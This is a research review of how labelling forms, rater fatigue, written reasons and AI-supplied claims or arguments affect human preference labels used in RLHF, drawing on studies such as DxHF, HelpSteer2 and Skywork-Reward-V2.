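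Suppose an interviewer asks whether you bought shoes last month and, if you say "yes", asks about the price and the shop. The interviewer then asks about coats. By the time you get to hats, you know that a "yes" will bring more questions. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys*, checked answers from a telephone survey against administrative records. People answered more accurately when all the yes-or-no questions came before any follow-ups, so they couldn't learn what a "yes" would lead to. But the underreporting didn't occur every time. Eckman estimates in *Motivated Misreporting*, an overview of this research, that households in a large US spending survey underreported purchases by about five percentage points in their first interview. Among more than 10,000 people who completed four interviews, the quality of answers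 didn't decline.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in a labelling experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. This half marked fewer figures as incorrect, accepting more of the wrong ones but also rejecting fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for other factors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't help.

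Requiring a list only for some answers can push raters towards the answers that don't need one. Suppose a model suggests a label for each of 100 pairs, and 80 of the suggestions are right. Without a list, a rater rejects 15 of the 20 wrong suggestions and 10 of the 80 right ones. If the form requires a list for every rejection, the rater might accept a fifth of the suggestions they would have rejected, and so reject only 12 wrong suggestions and 8 right ones. Accuracy falls from 85% to 84%, but agreement with the model rises from 75% to 80%. A project that checked only accuracy would see almost no harm, even though its labels had moved towards the model's suggestions.

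Requiring a list for strong preferences would push raters from "much better" to "slightly better". That does little harm if the project reduces every label to A or B, but it matters if training uses the strength of the preference. Requiring a list for close calls would push raters to claim to be surer than they are. If raters have to write a list whenever they disagree with an earlier rater, agreement will rise whether or not the labels improve.

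*Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) describes a project in which annotators who marked a comment as hateful had to add two more annotations, while those who chose "not hateful" had nothing more to add. The project didn't test whether the extra work affected the labels.

The more accurate telephone survey asked its follow-up questions last, but that won't work when raters have to list considerations before choosing. If raters learn which choices they must explain only after finishing a whole batch, they can't avoid the work by choosing differently, but they will be giving their reasons after they choose.

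A skip button also lets raters avoid hard items. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) reports fieldwork in which an annotator couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a game. A colleague advised her to skip it, because a low hourly count or poor accuracy would look bad in her evaluation. But Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite an experiment in which fewer than 3% of labellers used a "don't know" option, and the labels as a whole didn't change. Whether people abuse the button probably depends on how the project pays and evaluates them.

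### Do labels get worse during a session?

The usual objection to mandatory lists is that they will tire raters. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of fatigue in the data from the five layouts. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to get a hate-speech label, and 4.5 points less likely to get an offensive-language label. The tweets were in random order, so the later ones shouldn't have been milder.

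Fatigue is a plausible cause of the decline, but the study can't confirm it. Everyone who received a batch saw its tweets in the same order, and the researchers don't rule out a fault in the randomisation. There were no gold labels, so people may also have been too strict at first and then improved. People who clicked through 100 screens didn't show a clearly steeper decline than those who saw both questions together on 50 screens. That suggests an extra click has little effect, but writing a list is much more work.

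*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a bigger decline. Three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. In later batches, two of them also more often gave the same label many times in a row, as people do when they stop paying attention.

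But the best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Later batches took longer because the students had tests and deadlines. The students were supposed to work independently, but 0.98 is suspiciously high for a judgment of sentiment, and those working at the same time may have talked to each other. If they did, the early agreement was inflated and the real decline was smaller.

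Research on professional labelling gives some support to the fatigue explanation. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) studied two large image datasets labelled on a commercial platform and found that long continuous work within a shift helped predict when someone would disagree with the majority.

Other studies found little decline. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether passages from research papers were annoying. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the items. The other annotator's rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0% for one group of passages, but the rise came between two batches labelled on different days. The rate was flat within each batch, so fatigue during a session doesn't explain the rise.

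Speeding up isn't proof of fatigue either. Workers in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) spent less and less time on each statement they fact-checked, which the study attributes to learning. The Setswana students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but they sped up most while agreement was still stable.

Some research assumes a decline without measuring it. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tests a way of assigning work to tired annotators, but the annotators are simulated, and their fatigue rises whenever they pass a set number of labels. Its results therefore don't show how many lists a real person can write before their labels get worse. No published annotation study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have measured that, whether written reasons get shorter during a session, or how many more people quit when reasons are required.

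### Copied and AI-written reasons

There is better evidence that some people resist giving reasons. In the web-page projects, some workers filled compulsory boxes with useless comments or with text copied from the wrong page. Catching careless work by hand is laborious. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues had three untrained Mechanical Turk workers judge whether each of 400 texts was consistent with its source. The researchers reviewed every submission and sent rejected items back to be labelled again. Contracted raters might need less checking, but a developer would still have to pay someone to read their lists.

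Nahum and colleagues also note that crowd workers increasingly use AI models for their tasks. A model can fill four boxes in a few seconds with sensible points that would be hard to tell from a rater's own. In some ways this is worse than leaving the boxes empty, because a fluent list hides the fact that the rater skipped the work. And if the rater reads the model's points before choosing, they become supplied considerations, and the model's biases can influence what should be a human label.

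Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend recording how long people spend on each screen, which would help catch some raters who paste in text they didn't write. For example, a rater can't have written a hundred words that appear four seconds after the page loads. Raters could get past the check by retyping the text slowly, but that would remove most of the incentive to cheat.

### Asking for less

Asking raters for a shorter list is the simplest way to reduce the burden. Giving just one reason against their answer improved the calibration of Koriat's quiz-takers, though they gave it after choosing and it didn't clearly improve their accuracy.

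Another option is to ask for lists on a random sample of pairs. If a choice takes 60 seconds and a list adds 180, asking for a list on every pair raises the average time per pair to 240 seconds, but asking on one pair in ten raises it only to 78. Raters can't avoid the list by choosing differently, because they write it before they choose. The project can also compare labels made with and without lists. No study seems to have tested this, and any benefit may be limited to the sampled pairs unless raters read more carefully in general.

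Asking for lists only on close calls seems more efficient, but the project has to identify those pairs without relying on the rater's own answer. It could collect two labels without lists and ask a third rater for a list only when the two disagree. Liao and colleagues offer indirect support for rationing effort this way. In their simulations, cancelling the labels most likely to end up in the minority removed over 35% of repeat labels while preserving more than 99.9% of majority verdicts. But the questions were about images, and the results were compared with the majority's view, which could be wrong.

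Collecting more plain labels is also an alternative to using lists for close calls. Suppose plain labels are right 70% of the time, independently, and listing considerations first raises that to 80%. Two plain labels disagree on 42% of pairs. Adding a label made with a list for those pairs gives the right result for 83% of all pairs and takes an average of 221 seconds per pair. Collecting plain labels until three match gives the right result for 84% and takes an average of 234 seconds. To be worth using, lists would have to raise accuracy above 80% or correct mistakes that the other raters share.

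*Bias in the Loop* suggests having different people judge labels and correct them, so that those who judge a label never have to do the extra work of correcting it, but the study didn't test this. For preference labels, one person would write the considerations and another would read them and choose. This would save the second person time, but the person choosing would no longer be the one who lists the considerations.

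## Comparisons of AI answers: what RLHF projects ask raters to write, and when

Raters in RLHF projects often do more than pick an answer. They may score each answer, check its claims or write a sentence explaining their choice. Whether any of this resembles listing considerations first depends largely on when they do it.

### Work that comes before the choice

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had raters compare summaries of Reddit posts. Before seeing a post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which the paper calls a "naive interpretation". Then they compared the summaries on a nine-point scale. Raters wrote the interpretations first because someone who already knows the story fills in whatever a vague summary leaves out, and so may not notice that it's vague. In one post, a 20-year-old asked for advice about his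 first ever date, although he had had a girlfriend for three years. A human-written summary began "First date after 3 years in a relationship". A rater who hadn't seen the post would probably assume he had dated before, and would discover the mistake when they read the post.

Stiennon and colleagues write that this step helped them find ambiguities, but that is an impression, not a measured effect on labels. The step also differs from listing considerations first, since raters recorded what a text said, not how good it was. That might be an advantage, because raters who already have a favourite are less able to slant a plain restatement. Raters of AI answers could similarly write down what a user would do after reading each one. For the rice answers, they would write "throw it away" and "steam it and eat it", which shows the important difference without asking for pros and cons.

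*WebGPT* (2021) describes a much longer procedure for comparing answers from a model that searched the web and cited its sources. Raters judged how trustworthy the first answer's references were, then marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was. They did the same for the second answer, compared the two on narrower questions such as coherence, and only then gave an overall verdict. The stated aim was to reduce label noise by making comparisons less ambiguous. Each comparison took about ten minutes on average. Raters didn't do their own research, so they could miss a false claim from a normally reliable source.

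For most of the WebGPT project, raters had to complete every step on only 10% of comparisons, which is similar to asking for lists on a sample of pairs. On the rest, only the final verdict was compulsory. The project collected 21,548 comparisons, so roughly 2,000 would have required the full procedure. If the project picked these at random, comparing them with the others would have tested whether careful work beforehand changes the verdict, although raters could still do the optional steps, which would have reduced any difference. The description of the procedure in *WebGPT* doesn't include that comparison. The project also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other answers, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. In the end, the project trained it on the final verdicts alone.

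Raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used a simpler checklist. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the answers to the same prompt. A rater of the rice answers would have had to say whether the friendly one gave harmful advice before ranking it.

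But a rater who notices a fault still has to decide how much it should count. InstructGPT's instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when raters produced training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater could tick "harmful advice" both times and still rank the two rice answers in opposite orders. The same would happen with a list in the rater's own words, so a project that adds one also needs instructions on how to weigh the items.

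### Verdict first, reasons second

Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* also scored each answer before choosing, on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the final preference. The choices still added information beyond the helpfulness scores, because raters had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers tied on helpfulness.

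The raters also wrote a justification for each choice, and about 85% of these opened with the verdict. This doesn't show that the raters decided before weighing the answers, because people don't always write in the order they think. The sample justifications in the guidelines also opened with the verdict, so raters may have copied the style. Another 7.3% gave the verdict only at the end. The remaining 7.6% contained no such verdict, and some of those described each answer's strengths and weaknesses separately, which is the closest thing in the data to the four boxes. The project dropped this 7.6% from its set of justifications to keep them all in one format.

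*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor, asked raters for a justification of one or two sentences "alongside" their choice, which could mean before or after it. For another dataset, MultiPref, raters chose separately which answer was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). If raters made those choices before their overall choice, the three questions worked as fixed criteria, but the order isn't clear from that description.

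| Project | Before the overall choice | With the choice, or order unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues (history, 2020) | Written interpretation of each summary | Space for an explanation |
| *WebGPT* (history, 2021) | Checks on sources and claims, then narrower comparisons | n/a |
| InstructGPT (history, 2022) | Score and yes-or-no questions for each answer | n/a |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) | Five scores for each answer | Written justification |
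| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Unclear | Justification of one or two sentences |
| MultiPref, as described in *ResponseRank* | Unclear | Choices on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness |

### Why a dataset full of reasons isn't evidence

The HelpSteer datasets can't show whether writing reasons improves preference labels, because every rater wrote them and there is no comparison group. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters agreed with a kappa of 0.89 (a version that counts large disagreements more heavily), and reward models trained on the data beat the previous best by about ten points on two standard tests. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering.

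Filtering alone greatly increases measured agreement between raters. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the raw labels had a kappa of only 0.489, even though the raters had scored each answer and justified every choice. The project then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs with no overall winner raised it to 0.878. If five raters give a pair −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer, the filter keeps 1, 2 and 2. The pair then looks like a clear win for the second answer, though two of the five raters preferred the first.

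Differences between datasets are also hard to explain even when the form is the same. In HelpSteer3-Preference, verdicts on general, science and coding prompts clustered around "better" for one side or the other, while verdicts on multilingual prompts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a different company supplied the multilingual raters, or because the multilingual prompts were easier. The difference in company is not enough by itself to explain the gap, because verdicts in the earlier dataset also clustered around a tie, and its raters came from the company that handled the other three groups. Easier prompts are not enough by themselves either, because the coding prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones. Since the cause of this gap is uncertain, a gap between two projects with different forms, raters and prompts is very weak evidence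 about the effect of the forms.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports one experiment on using raters' reasons as training text. A model trained to write the human justification and then the verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers. A similar model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%. Both models learned from the labels of people who had written justifications, so the experiment can't show whether writing them made the labels better or worse.

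A more modest use of written reasons is to check labels that look odd. Stiennon and colleagues' raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human-written summary surprisingly often. The researchers read the explanations for 20 strong preferences of this kind and found that they made sense. Thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The explanations gave the researchers reason to trust labels they might otherwise have blamed on careless raters.

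### Highlighting words in summaries

Controlled comparisons of labelling forms are rarer than datasets. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six trained raters a new tool that highlighted any word they clicked throughout the article and its five summaries, so they could quickly see what each summary had kept. Raters judged 500 documents using the form with this tool and 500 using the old form, with three raters per document.

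Agreement on the best summary fell from an average kappa of 0.59 with the old form to 0.46 with the new one. However, the old form asked only for the best summary, while the new one asked raters to rank as many of the top summaries as they liked. The raters had also used the old form for six months, and kappa was 0.52 over the last 100 labels with the new form, so unfamiliarity probably caused some of the drop.

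The individual figures don't suggest that highlighting lowered agreement either. Average agreement with colleagues fell by 0.10 and 0.16 for the two raters who highlighted most, and by between 0.12 and 0.23 for three who highlighted less. It rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46, for the one rater who never highlighted anything. With only six raters, this is weak evidence. The tool was also optional, and raters didn't have to connect a highlight to their choice, whereas the web-page workers had to quote a passage in support of their rating.

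All six raters said the tool was useful, including the one who never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may feel they should praise a new form. A project that tries out lists should therefore look at what raters do with them, not just whether they say they like them. The study also found that how often raters changed their top choice was related to how much they agreed with each other. A form could record these changes to find difficult pairs without giving raters extra work.

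### Scoring answers one at a time

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tests whether raters reach the same verdict when they score answers separately as when they compare them directly. Thirty-three people on a graduate computer science course did both, using 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early RLHF data. In one task, each person rated single answers from 1 to 5. In the other, done at a different time, the same person saw the answers in pairs and chose A, B or neither. Two people judged each pair.

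Neither format was clearly more reliable. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for choices inferred from which answer had the higher single rating. But a rater's own verdicts matched across the two formats only 60% of the time. In 28% of cases the rater had a preference in one format and none in the other, and in 12% the preference reversed.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. But ordinary inconsistency among raters could explain much of the mismatch, since the repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was only 68% even with the same format. Some raters would have had to do the same task twice to separate the two causes.

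Raters also sharply disagreed on different pairs depending on the format, with an overlap of only about a quarter. This is a problem for projects that want to ask for lists only on close calls, because a pair that looks close on one form may not look close on another. But each pair had just two raters, so some of the sharp disagreements were probably due to chance.

The study also gives a reason to trust the 0.90 correlation in HelpSteer2-Preference a little less. When people rated and compared answers on separate occasions, the correlation was 0.55. The higher figure comes from averages over several raters with outliers removed, which would raise the correlation anyway. But some raters may also have preferred the answer they had just scored higher in order to be consistent, just as raters who list considerations first may choose the answer that fits their list.

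### Changing the question

The most direct evidence that a form can change what a reward model learns comes from a driving game. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules and showed them pairs of short clips of a van's route. They wanted people to judge the clips by the standard the training algorithm assumes. One such standard is partial return, the points collected during the clip. Another is regret, how far the van's moves fell short of the best available.

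Suppose the van starts five moves from a goal worth 50 points, loses 1 point per move and gains 1 point per coin. In one three-move clip, it picks up a coin but ends up eight moves from the goal. In the other, it drives three moves towards the goal. The first clip scores −2 and the second −3, so the first is better on partial return. But the best possible total from the start is 45. The van can finish with at most 40 after the first clip ($-2 + 42$) and 45 after the second ($-3 + 48$). The regrets are 5 and 0, so the second clip is better on regret.

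The researchers tried showing people each clip's partial return or regret, training them to work it out, and changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes (for partial return) or reflected better decision-making (for regret). They then checked how often the learned rewards led to near-perfect driving.

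| Change | Intended standard | People, changed and control groups | Labels closer to the standard? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip's value shown | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Clip's value shown | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
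| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Most groups were tiny, and the significance tests for the labels treat up to 500 choices by ten people as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers compared the learned rewards by looking at curves, without a formal test. They suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out, which would explain why that training didn't carry over. People in the control group already leaned towards regret without help, so there was also less room for improvement.

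Training people to use partial return moved their labels in the intended direction, but the reward learned from those labels was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of inferring rewards from choices based on partial return. Measuring only how listing considerations first changes the labels could therefore be misleading about its effect on the reward model.

The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to direct attention to where the van ended up. The question moved labels significantly towards regret, which wasn't the standard they wanted.

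None of these people listed reasons, and the game had a known scoring rule, which most AI answers lack. The distinction between partial return and regret also mostly disappears when a model gives a single answer instead of making a series of moves. Even so, changing a few words in the final question may be enough to change the labels on AI answers. A team that adds a list and also changes "Which answer do you prefer?" to "Which answer is better overall?" won't know which change affected the labels.

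### No direct trial

None of these projects or experiments randomly assigned raters to list points for and against two AI answers before choosing between them. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, that the effects of subtle changes to these interfaces are not well studied. For now, the evidence for listing first in RLHF comes from other tasks, such as judging web pages or pricing cars.

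A project could run the missing trial by copying the 10% rule in *WebGPT*. It would randomly choose which pairs require a list, ask the same final question on every pair, and hide the list boxes on all other pairs so raters can't fill them in voluntarily. It could then check both sets of labels against gold labels and, if it had enough labels, train a reward model on each set.

Stiennon and colleagues found that one rater's label matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the most common label among three raters matched it 77% of the time. Three raters would have reached 81% if their mistakes had been independent, but they probably shared some mistakes, and the researchers' own choices weren't fully reliable. On a task like this, if listing considerations first tripled the time per label, it would have to raise a single rater's match above 77% to beat adding two raters.

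The choice of gold labels would matter a lot in such a trial. On one set of summaries, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so using one researcher's choices as gold could hide a real improvement. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Those comparisons would make a better gold set, as long as the discussion corrected mistakes rather than just leading everyone to adopt the most confident person's view.

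## Claims and criteria supplied to the rater: DxHF and Skywork-Reward-V2

Writing a list takes time, and a careless rater may write very little. A developer could instead have an AI model pick out the points for the rater to read before choosing. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces and tests an interface that does this for pairs of AI answers.

DxHF first uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to break every sentence into single claims, keeping the original words where possible. A second model then scores each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Finally, it draws lines between similar claims in the two answers and labels each line with a keyword. The full answers stay on the screen, and raters can hide the claims.

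In the rice example, answer A's explanation would become three claims: some bacteria survive cooking, they can leave a toxin, and reheating does not destroy the toxin. Answer B's reassurance would become two: plenty of people do this, and the rice will be fine once it steams. The interface would probably link the last claim of each answer under a keyword such as "reheating", which would make the contradiction easy to see. The claim that bacteria can leave a toxin would have no matching claim in B, so an attentive rater might notice that B omits it.

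### 160 raters and ten pairs

In the main trial, 160 people recruited online each judged five pairs as plain text and five with DxHF. Plain text came first half of the time. Their choices matched the gold labels 61.6% of the time with plain text and 66.3% with DxHF, a statistically significant difference of about 38 judgments out of 800. Among the 138 people who were not fully certain, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. DxHF added an average of 18 seconds per judgment.

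The extra time a DxHF label takes looks worthwhile. If three independent plain labels are each right 61.6% of the time, their majority is right 67% of the time, only slightly more often than one DxHF label. Three plain labels also take longer than one DxHF label if each takes more than nine seconds, and the trial excluded people who took less than ten seconds.

The main weakness is that there were only ten pairs. If DxHF had raised accuracy by 47 points on one pair and done nothing for the other nine, the average gain would still be 4.7 points. The significance test shows that the result probably isn't due to chance in who took part, but not that it would hold for other pairs.

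The larger gain among less certain people is also hard to interpret. People rated their certainty after choosing, so the interface may have affected who counted as uncertain. If that result leaves out the other 22 people completely, the averages imply that those 22 did about 6 points worse with DxHF, a difference of only about seven judgments.

The gold labels came from HH-RLHF, a set of human choices that Anthropic collected. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) reports that the raters saw two texts side by side and picked one. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with people who used a plain form. If DxHF helped someone spot an error that Anthropic's raters had missed, the better label would count as wrong.

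Mistakes in the gold labels could hide part of a real improvement. If the labels are right on 75% of pairs and a rater's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, a rater whose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% would agree with the labels only 65% of the time, up from 60%. But the measured gain could also overstate the improvement, if the claims simply drew raters towards the more popular answer. Shi and colleagues report that choices made with DxHF varied less and came closer to the consensus, which would happen whether raters became more accurate or were just drawn to the popular answer.

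The trial also left out many of the raters and pairs that a real project has to handle. Shi and colleagues wanted DxHF to help people who rush, but they excluded the fastest raters. They also removed pairs that required specialist knowledge, answers with fewer than five sentences, and pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words. The rice pair would have been removed for length alone. Because of the 30-word limit, the trial provides little evidence about whether claims stop raters from favouring the longer answer.

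Shi and colleagues say DxHF suits factual comparisons better than judgments of tone, style or coherence. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without getting an overall impression of the text. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) found a similar limit when legal experts scored AI answers one point at a time instead of as a whole. Their agreement improved by 11% on correctness but stayed low on relevance.

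### The simulation and the ablation

Before the trial, Shi and colleagues ran a simulation with 50 pairs. GPT-4o scored the helpfulness of whole answers or single claims from 0 to 1. A formula then turned the difference in scores into a choice, and the researchers varied its rationality parameter $\beta$. When $\beta$ was below 2, all the simulated raters that used claims were more accurate than the one that used whole answers. The simulated rater with relevance ranking and links was the most accurate at every value of $\beta$.

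However, the published formula adds up the claims' scores, although the text calls the result an average. If two whole answers score 0.8 and 0.6 and $\beta$ is 1, the simulated rater picks the better one 55% of the time. If each answer is then split into ten claims with the same average scores, the totals are 8 and 6, and the rater picks the better answer 88% of the time, even though its judgment is no better. If the simulation used totals, this could explain much of the advantage at low $\beta$. Totals would also favour whichever answer contains more claims.

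A second trial, an ablation, removed either the links or the grey shading to see which features mattered. Thirty-six people each judged three pairs with each version. They matched the gold labels in 72 of 108 judgments with the full interface, 71 without the links and 68 without the shading. They also rated the full version as the most useful, but raters often praise new tools.

The ablation had no plain-text version, and neither trial tested whether raters would have done as well with 18 more seconds on the plain text. So it's unclear whether splitting the answers helped or the interface just slowed people down.

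### Where the decomposition principle comes from

DxHF is based on the decomposition principle, the idea that people judge better when they break a hard question into easier ones. Shi and colleagues cite *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), in which Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon asked 151 students to estimate quantities such as how many pounds of tobacco the US produced in 1969. Some students estimated the total directly. Others estimated quantities such as the population, the share of people who smoked and how much they smoked, and the researchers calculated the total from these estimates.

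In one group, the typical direct estimate for tobacco was wrong by a factor of 18.0, while the typical estimate built from parts was wrong by a factor of 7.4. For the number of families in the country, which students knew more about, both methods were typically wrong by a factor of only 1.3. Across all groups, breaking the question down did significantly better than estimating directly in 9 of 13 comparisons and slightly worse in one.

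Estimating quantities is very different from labelling preferences. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed earlier results and found that decomposition helped with nine problems involving extreme and uncertain quantities, but not with six others. Raters choosing between two answers have no such quantity to estimate. The students' estimates were also combined by arithmetic, whereas raters using DxHF have to combine the claims in their heads.

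A small side test by Armstrong and colleagues is more relevant to listing considerations first. Eleven students broke two problems down themselves, and eleven others received a ready-made breakdown. Those who made their own did worse on both problems. The difference wasn't significant, but it is a reason to doubt that people benefit more from points they think of themselves.

### Criteria supplied with each pair

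A project can also tell raters what to look for without listing what the answers contain. In *LMUnit*, Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) compared three ways for 15 experienced annotators to judge answers to 20 queries. One group just chose the answer they preferred, a second first scored each answer against a general quality specification, and a third first answered yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it mentions a specific regulation. Four experienced annotators had written four to eight of these questions for each query.

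Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.04 for simple choices, 0.32 with the specification and 0.52 with the questions. There was no accuracy check, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the choices were better. Annotators who answered the questions chose the answer that passed the most tests 89% of the time. They seem to have mostly followed the number of tests passed, so a fault that no question covered might have had little effect on their choices.

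*Skywork-Reward-V2* measured how supplied criteria affected the trained reward model. The same annotators labelled three sets of pairs, each with a different amount of help. The project then trained a reward model on each set and averaged its scores on several benchmarks. The starting model scored 71.0.

| What annotators had | Reward-model score | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
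| Criteria and guidelines as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Search, AI tools and the full protocol as well | 74.2 | 3.2 |

AI models wrote the criteria for each pair, giving the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what a user would want, and a guideline for choosing. The criteria added only 0.7 points over plain labelling. Reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators started, so the criteria may have contributed very little. The full protocol added a further 2.1 points, which are harder to attribute to differences between the sets.

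But the full protocol combined many kinds of help. Annotators could use search engines and leading AI models, had to look up facts, and had AI models run code to check it. They also followed separate rules for different types of task. In the main project, AI models marked many answers as correct or incorrect before an annotator read them, and these suggested labels could have anchored the annotator's judgment. The experiment can't separate the effects of these aids from each other or from the effect of any extra time annotators spent.

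Practice could also explain the result, because the same people labelled all three sets and would have been most experienced with the full protocol if they used it last. It's also unclear from the description whether the AI models had access to the original dataset's labels when they wrote the guidelines. If they did, a guideline could have passed the original label on to the annotator. Annotators rated a sample of the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 for quality, but a guideline that hints at the right answer might also get a high rating.

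A second comparison suggests that the tools mostly helped with facts. A combination of AI and human work matched the project's gold labels on 87% of objective pairs, compared with 81% for people without AI tools. On subjective pairs the figures were 77% and 76%, even though the gold labels came from people who had used AI tools, which should favour the combined method.

### Arguments that narrow the gap between right and wrong

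Supplied material can also make judgments worse. For *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of answers to 100 everyday questions from two tests, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading an argument by GPT-4o for the answer, one against it, or both. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was "bedroom", and the argument against it was that people often share bedrooms.

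Here are the average ratings for right and wrong answers. Ratings without arguments come from an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

| Arguments shown | Social IQA: right, wrong | Gap | CommonsenseQA: right, wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11, 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35, 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84, 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91, 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72, 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28, 1.96 | 1.32 |
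| Both | 3.36, 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70, 2.24 | 1.46 |

The arguments narrowed the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers in every case. Even arguments for a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it sound less certain. The balanced arguments in the last row are the most worrying for preference labels, because they resemble having an AI model fill in the four boxes. They cut the gap by 45% on one test and 25% on the other.

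The experiment tested supplied arguments under unfavorable conditions, because GPT-4o had to argue both sides however weak the case was, and people rated one answer at a time instead of comparing two. People were also not randomly assigned to rate answers without arguments. Still, a few sentences from an AI model changed people's ratings on questions that most adults can answer without help.

### Evidence, explanations and verdicts

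Two fact-checking experiments show that the type of help matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked details that an AI model had supposedly extracted from science articles. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages picked by a keyword search, and a third had an AI model's explanation of whether the detail was right.

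| Help | Time per detail | Accuracy | Details accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The AI model's explanations saved 20 seconds per detail, but people who read them caught only about two in five errors. Overall accuracy still didn't differ significantly between the groups, because people with the explanations accepted almost every correct detail. The prompt had asked the model to justify each detail, which probably made its explanations too favourable. The passages saved less time but didn't make people miss more errors.

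*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested nine ways to help people check sentences from AI answers. On the 280 sentences where the AI assistant was least confident, people were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with search results and quotations from web pages. This evidence helped when the assistant's own verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they did even better if the verdict was right but significantly worse if it was wrong. Showing two opposing cases neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored them.

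In a later round, when the raters had more practice, quotations no longer helped, and showing the assistant's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. A project that supplies considerations to the same raters over time would therefore need to keep checking that the considerations still help.

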